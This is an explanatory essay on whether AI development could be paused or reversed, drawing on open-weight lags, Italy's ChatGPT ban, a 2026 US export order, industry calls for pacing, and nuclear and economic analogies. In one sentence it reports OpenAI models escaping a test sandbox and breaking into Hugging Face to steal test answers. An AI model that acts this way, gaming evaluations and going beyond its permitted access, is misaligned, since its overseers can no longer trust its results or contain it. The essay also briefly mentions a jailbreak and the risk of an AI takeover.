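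In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. For the first months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer for cyber skills, such as finding security holes in software. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, while a British government institute had found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

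The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since public questions can end up in a model's training data.

These estimates are backward-looking. A researcher typically takes an open model's score and finds when a closed model first reached it. In mid-June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month gap how long an open model would take to match it.

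More importantly, any of these lags can understate the delay from stopping a leader, because followers learn from what the leader did. Suppose a follower matches a new model after four months but would have needed 12 months to get there alone. If the leader had never built the model, the world would have waited 12 months for it, even though the measured lag is four.

It is hard to establish how much followers depend on leaders. At the very least, followers learn that a thing is possible, which was most of what Google was missing in 2020. They also read papers and use shared software tools, and they may use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2026 American security agencies accused six companies of this in a joint advisory, according to Timewell, a Japanese consultancy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi,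 denied distilling. If the accusations are true, the followers got some of their speed directly from the companies they were chasing, and would have lost it if those companies had stopped.

The open-weight lag may understate the delay from a single company stopping, but it may also overstate it, because it is measured from the best closed model, whoever made it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the next-best model would probably come from OpenAI or Google, which are closer behind than the open-weight developers and do their own research. GPT-3 was different because in 2020 hardly anyone else was convinced that a model of that scale was worth building.

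### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses Italy's ban as a natural experiment. It covers about 8,200 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. It compares the change in the Italians' work after the ban with the change in the others' work over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

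They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program published for others to use, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 2.4 per cent of these programmers published a release. After the ban, the share rose by 0.2 percentage points in the control countries and fell by about 1.0 in Italy. The difference of 1.2 points is half the normal 2.4 per cent. The sample included fewer than a thousand such Italians, so the difference amounts to roughly a dozen missing releases a day. The broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

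People also looked for ways around the block. The Italian share of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Over the week, the use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers lost output mainly because they spent time trying to regain access to ChatGPT.

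Their later version replaces this one and no longer includes the 50 per cent figure. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at more than 36,000 users and added Spain. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output over the four working days after the ban, except that Italians closed about a third fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Beginners may have been trusting wrong answers, or ChatGPT may have been distracting them.

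*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6 per cent more. Beginners' output fell most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found over only four working days.

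The longer study is probably the better guide to the effect of a month without ChatGPT. A 6.4 per cent loss over 20 working days is about a day and a quarter of work for each programmer, averaged over users and non-users. That loss is real but small, given that ChatGPT was then the best-known AI product in the world. But programmers still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and ChatGPT was so new that few firms had reorganised their work around it. The same ban today would interrupt far more work, although blocked users would also have many more alternatives.

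### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an export control order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone and left its older models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

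Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people find security holes. It replied that the demonstration it saw had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

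The best figures on what users did in between come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracks each company's share of the tokens (short pieces of words) passing through it. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of 9 June to 17.6 per cent in the week of 23 June. GLM, Z.ai's family of models, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 per cent, which the post presents as a gain at Anthropic's expense.

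Part of that fall comes from where the comparison starts. In the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic handled 4.6 trillion tokens, or 19.1 per cent of a total of about 24 trillion. In the last full week of the withdrawal, it handled 5.6 trillion, or 17.6 per cent of 32 trillion. Anthropic was therefore handling over a fifth more text without its best model than before the model's release, in a market that had grown by a third.

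Z.ai also launched GLM-5.2, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, on 16 June. Some developers would have tried it even without the withdrawal. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counted a twentieth week in which Chinese models led American ones by mid-September, which suggests that the lead began around the start of May. Open-weight models handled 31 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2025 and 78 per cent in late November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, so their tokens cost about ten times as much on average. The shift began before the withdrawal, which may have sped it up a little.

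The order seems to have affected Anthropic's revenue only briefly. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August press report, attributes a June dip in the company's revenue growth largely to the order and says growth had since rebounded. Fable 5 then struggled for ordinary commercial reasons. Businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July.

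Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was withdrawn, so hardly any had come to depend on it. A withdrawal after a year would have been a much harsher test. Even so, the interruption gave customers and investors reason to worry about another. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that similar government action could happen again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported new doubts about relying on American AI.

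### What one firm or one country can change by stopping

A firm that stops now can expect to change who leads and, for some months, how good the best available model is. It can also change how the technology is released. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and o1 through its own service and could have withdrawn either. Meta and DeepSeek gave others copies of the models that matched them, and DeepSeek could not have recalled R1 from the people who had downloaded it. A leader that drops out for the sake of safety therefore lets whoever comes next decide how to release the technology.

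How much a country can change depends on which companies it controls. Italy could cut off ChatGPT only for people in Italy, and they could still reach it through a VPN. The American order made two Anthropic models unavailable worldwide, even through a VPN, because Anthropic is an American company. But the order did not apply to other companies' models, and Anthropic kept developing new ones. OpenAI, which had first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, made it generally available in July.

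If the United States stopped all its AI companies, users would be left with mostly Chinese models several months behind. The resulting delay would depend on how much the Chinese developers had been learning from the Americans. If they kept up their old pace without the Americans, the world would stay about four months behind where it would have been. If they slowed to half that pace, it would be ten months behind after a year and 16 after two. Today's measured lag is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

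Nobody has tried a worldwide stop. The proposed coordinated slowdowns would come closest to one. Every interruption so far has left people with another model to use and rivals free to build the next one. In a worldwide stop, people would have no foreign service to reach through a VPN and would have to rely on the models they already had, ordinary software and other people.

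## The arguments over whether AI use could be reversed

Many people think a worldwide stop to AI could never happen or never last. They usually give one of four reasons: nobody can unlearn how to build AI, rivals would carry on, copies of the models are everywhere, or too many people depend on them. Each reason draws on the history of an older technology, such as the atomic bomb or the railway.

The strength of each argument depends on what somebody wants to undo. They might want to get rid of existing models, which are files of numbers on computers, or end frontier training, the building of models more capable than any so far, which takes vast numbers of chips. Or they might want people and firms to stop using AI in everyday life. Only a lasting fall in everyday use would be a reversal. An end to frontier training would look more like American nuclear power after the 1970s, when utilities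 ordered no new reactors for about 30 years but kept running the ones they had.

### Whether people can unlearn a technology

In these arguments, people usually compare AI to nuclear weapons, which they say nobody can uninvent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps earlier, when people first controlled fire.

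The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the saying that the bomb cannot be uninvented in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They separate explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Explicit knowledge of physics can survive in textbooks, but a skill dies out if nobody practises it and teaches it to someone younger.

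Their evidence starts with how badly the physicists who made the first atomic bomb underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 43 people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

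Later programmes had to repeat much of this work. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Even with top priority from Stalin, Soviet scientists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs abroad but still had no bomb in 1991, about fifteen years after its programme began, partly because of an Israeli air raid and the difficulty of enriching uranium.

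MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty people from the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook and failed. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Some of the people they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much judgement the work required. The two sociologists conclude that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they described reinventing the weapons as much harder than most people think, though not impossible.

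They concede that a new programme would avoid many doubts and dead ends because everybody now knows a bomb is possible, that engineers can learn some of the skills in nuclear power stations, and that a crude bomb might need much less skill than the ones in today's arsenals. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a test of that last point in the 1960s, when the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design that experts thought would work, but they never had to build it, and the Soviet and Iraqi engineers met many of their difficulties in building. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, also thinks weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn"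 after a long gap.

Some of the skill in training AI models is tacit too. When Meta's engineers copied GPT-3, they had to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months, mostly because machines kept failing. But AI skills would be far harder to lose than weapons skills. Universities all over the world teach the basic methods, and programmers share much of the rest as software, which anybody can copy exactly. Someone who found an old model and had a suitable computer could also run it the same day, while someone who found an old bomb design would still have to build the bomb.

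Making the chips depends more on hands-on skill. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, delayed production at its first Arizona factory by about a year because it could not find enough skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. If every such factory closed for twenty years, much of that skill would probably be lost. But hardly anyone proposes closing them, because they also make the chips in phones and cars.

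Reversing the use of a technology may not require forgetting how to make it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* describes how the physicist Edward Teller wanted to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, an idea that is still known but not used. South Africa's arsenal is a stronger example, since governments do want nuclear weapons. The country built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, while the engineers who had made them were still alive and knew how to make more. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and thinks disarmament lasts longer the more of that system, including the skills, a country takes apart. The equivalent for AI would be dispersing the chips and companies and ending the expectation that the best model wins, while textbooks on AI could remain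 available.

### Whether rivals would carry on

In January Amodei also argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thought a slight slowdown was possible at most, if democracies kept chips and chip-making machines from autocracies for a few years and used the lead to build more carefully.

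Over the next few months the companies became more alarmed. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for an American regulator, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its training as a result.

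A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can follow. They did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

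Critics called the statement an attempt to capture regulators, a display of virtue, or naive about China, and asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all these complaints. The signatories answered the last one by arguing that a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors and would barely delay the industry's next model.

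On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to think that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with what the models could do. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that the American government consider exempting safety agreements from competition law, and that democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman promptly agreed to the evaluators. The legal worry proved justified when, within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic,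 OpenAI and two rivals, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported.

Amodei gave up only his claim that nobody could substantially slow AI. He still thinks that refusing to build it would hand it to authoritarian powers, and he still expects progress to seem fast. In his second essay on pacing, in November, he repeated his belief, which he says he has held for years, that the size of AI's risks depends on what people choose to do. No treaty or new method of inspection had appeared between January and September, but he had come to think the danger was greater and that more was worth trying. When other people call a slowdown impossible, they may likewise mean that it would take more sacrifice than they think the danger justifies.

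The prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses to describe the companies' position, is a situation in which each side does better by cheating although both would be better off if neither did. Inspection can change that. Suppose two countries agree to stop frontier training, and keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each. Cheating in secret is worth 15, and a cheat whom inspectors catch ends up with 4. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability $q$, then cheating is worth

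$$15(1 - q) + 4q = 15 - 11q$$

which is less than 10 once $q$ is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. Inspectors could miss half the cheats and the agreement would still hold. But if secret success were worth 100, they would have to catch about 94 per cent. A country that believes the winner will dominate the world therefore needs nearly perfect inspection, and one that expects only a commercial advantage does not.

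Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

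Frontier training is easier to inspect than most secret work because it uses so much electricity. A gigawatt can run about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and a site of that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the two governments to use their new dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither idea would catch a country that trained a model on its existing chips while claiming to serve customers, so inspectors would also need some information about what the chips were doing.

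People usually cite the nuclear arms race here. Fear of a German bomb drove the Americans to build theirs, and the Soviet Union followed. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads later fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, mostly because Washington and Moscow agreed to dismantle weapons while each was still the other's chief enemy. They never got to zero, though, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because warheads are easier to count than training runs and neither side was making money from them.

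### Whether copies put AI beyond recall

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because no company or government can recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it. A comparable case is PGP, an encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 and that spread abroad despite export rules. To show the limits of those rules, he later had its source code printed as a book, which anybody could legally mail overseas.

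The argument that AI use could not be reversed is very strong for existing open-weight models. Governments could make it illegal to share them, and most companies would comply, but some copies would remain. There is also little political will to try. Anthropic did not sign a July open letter in which technology companies defended open-weight models, but it said it had never advocated banning them, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Closed models differ because their owners can delete them, and regulators can make them do so. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition software that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent.

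Copies of AI models are also less useful by themselves than copies of PGP, which ran on any home computer. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least nine of them. Most people who use the largest open models therefore do so through a data centre, which a government can find. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and they keep getting better.

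Few companies can make the chips. TSMC produces about nine in ten of the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it delivered 44 in 2024. Governments that controlled the two companies' sales could decide who could train large models, which is why Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to their adversaries. He credits American export controls with much of America's lead.

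Such control has limits. Chinese companies make less advanced chips with older machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls also give China a reason to hurry. They may help the countries that impose them stay ahead for some years but do little to persuade China to join an agreement.

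Cutting off chips would slow training much more than it would reduce everyday use, because existing chips would keep working. If nobody could buy new chips and a tenth of the remaining ones failed each year, about 35 per cent would be left after ten years. But if better software each year halved the computing needed per answer, the surviving chips could give 1.8 times as many answers each year as the year before, so AI use could grow for a long time while the number of chips fell.

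### Whether people depend on AI too much to give it up

More than a billion people use AI, and people who think this makes its use irreversible often compare it with electricity. No government could switch off the grid, because hospitals, water pumps and almost every job rely on it. AI is much newer. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and nearly everyone who now works with AI did the same kind of work without it until recently. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 per cent during the four weeks in 2023 when Italy blocked ChatGPT. The loss would be larger now, but the water supply would keep running.

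People have also given up widely used products. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11 per cent do today. This decline took some sixty years and happened without a ban on cigarettes, as doctors published evidence of the harm and governments taxed tobacco and restricted smoking in public places. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, were phased out faster. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out because they were destroying the ozone layer, and production had almost ended by 2010. Chemical companies had found replacements, so people could keep their refrigerators. Reversing AI use in the same way would require a substitute that provides most of what people now get from AI.

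Dependence on AI is growing, though, and it is partly financial. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. A ban would take away much of that wealth, including from people who never use a chatbot.

The loss of tacit knowledge would also make AI use harder to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the skills behind a technology disappear when people stop practising them, and the same is true of the skills a technology replaces. If young programmers, translators and paralegals never learn to work without AI, each year's retirements will remove some of the people who can. If careers last forty years and workers are spread evenly by age, a quarter of those people would have retired after ten years and half after twenty. Giving up AI in 2026 would mean going back to a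 way of working that most people remember, but by 2046 somebody would have to teach it again, perhaps from books.

### Which target each argument protects

| Argument | Existing models | Frontier training | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can unlearn it | Strong, since running a saved model takes little skill | Moderate, since it still needs chips and practised engineers | Weak, since people can give up what they remember |
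| Rivals would carry on | Strong, since one country's deletions leave others' copies | Strong, unless each side can check on the other | Moderate, since firms without AI may lose business |
| Copies are everywhere | Very strong for open-weight models, weak for closed ones | Weak, since a copy does not supply the chips to train its successor | Moderate, since large models need data centres |
| Too many people depend on it | Moderate, since users would resist losing them | Weak, since users would keep what they have | Moderate now, stronger each year |

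People who argue about reversal often defend a claim about one kind of reversal and then assert a claim about another. Nobody can erase R1, but that doesn't show that governments couldn't stop companies from training a model a hundred times as expensive. Rivalry is the only strong obstacle to ending frontier training, and agreements have sometimes restrained rivalry. Ending everyday use is a different problem, because a government would have to take something away from its own voters.

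If frontier training stopped, developers could still improve existing models cheaply, connect them to more tools and find new uses for them. AI use would very likely keep rising.

### What opponents and supporters of a stop want

Few people ask for all AI to disappear. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among those who come closest. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) encourages people to resist text and image generators at work and in public services. They think companies exaggerate what these products can do and use them to make jobs worse. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models that contained its articles. These demands are about harm to particular people, and a country could meet some of them on its own.

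Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much stricter but narrower measure, a worldwide ban on further AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds an AI far cleverer than people will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. They propose international monitoring of all powerful chips, and suggest allowing unmonitored use of up to eight of the best chips of 2024. The ban would not reverse AI use, since people could in principle keep using today's chatbots, but it would need more intrusive inspection than any treaty so far.

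Supporters of a slowdown mostly expect AI to arrive and want more time first. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

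Others would like rules, but not from the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws change what is profitable to build. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everybody to slow down. A leading company may be sincere about the danger and still benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors from catching up.

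Opponents of any slowdown object partly on grounds of power. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump in treating AI as a race that somebody will win. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, mocked Dario Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules.

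The other argument is that a delay would leave people without help. Amodei takes it seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The founders of Mechanize base much of their case for speed on it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With a world population of eight billion, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 13,000.

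That number is small, which is why people who take such a disaster seriously are willing to wait. But a delay might not lower the chance of disaster at all, and could raise it if the careful companies paused while careless ones caught up. People who think AI could never kill everybody see no benefit in waiting and count only the 600,000.

### Whether a bust could do what a ban could not

If investors lost faith in AI, companies in every country that relied on them would have less to spend, without any need for a treaty, inspectors or trust between rivals. Some critics of AI hope for such a bust. Railways and the internet stayed in everyday use after their crashes, which gives these critics little reason to expect a bust to end everyday use of AI. But those technologies did not have to keep getting more expensive in order to improve. Passengers in 1850 could ride on track that was already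 there, and after 2000 internet companies could carry many years' growth in traffic on cables that others had already paid for.

AI models have improved largely because developers spent more on each one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Better software made each unit of computing go nearly three times as far each year, while computing per dollar rose by only about 30 per cent a year. If computing grew 4.5 times and software improved 2.8 times, the combined growth was 12.6 times a year. With budgets frozen, growth would come only from cheaper chips and better software, and would fall to 1.3 × 2.8, or about 3.6 times a year. A year's worth of growth at the earlier rate would then take about two years.

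Software progress might slow too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on the same expensive chips. If software improved at half its former pace, the combined growth would be about 2.2 times a year, and AI would take more than three years to make the progress it used to make in one. A five-year freeze would then leave AI two and a half to three and a half years behind where it would have been. That would be a longer delay than Amodei asked for, and it would happen without the coordination he thought necessary.

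Several things might shorten the delay. Leading companies now earn large sums from customers, so they could keep training models with less outside money. Bankrupt data-centre owners would sell or rent their chips cheaply, which would let a laboratory with a fixed budget train a larger model. AI now does part of the research, and software may be improving faster than in 2024. Researchers also kept working through the last slump. In 1997, ten years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a method for training neural networks with long memories, which phone companies later used to recognise speech.

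Governments could also replace the lost investment. The Chinese state might keep paying for AI after American investors had stopped, in which case the bust would act like a ban in one country. Companies short of money might also cut safety research before they cut the products that bring in revenue. The slowdown would then fail to produce the research that its supporters wanted more time for.

In a 2023 column for the magazine Locus, the writer Cory Doctorow distinguished bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave almost nothing. The internet boom left cheap servers and a generation of young people who had learned to build websites. After an AI crash, he expected the biggest models to be shut down once investors stopped covering their costs, and smaller ones that run on ordinary computers to survive. More recently he has said a crash would leave cheap chips, programmers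 who are good at applied statistics, and free models that transcribe recordings, describe pictures and summarise documents.

Doctorow's forecast for the biggest models looks less likely than it did in 2023. Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its costs, so a modest rise in prices or a cut in research would close the gap. A buyer could run the existing models at a profit even if nobody would lend money to train new ones. The chips would not last as long as cable, and their owners would have to replace them within years. But everything on Doctorow's list would make AI cheaper to use. After the kind of bust he describes, a small firm could probably afford more AI than before, though the models might not improve much for some years.
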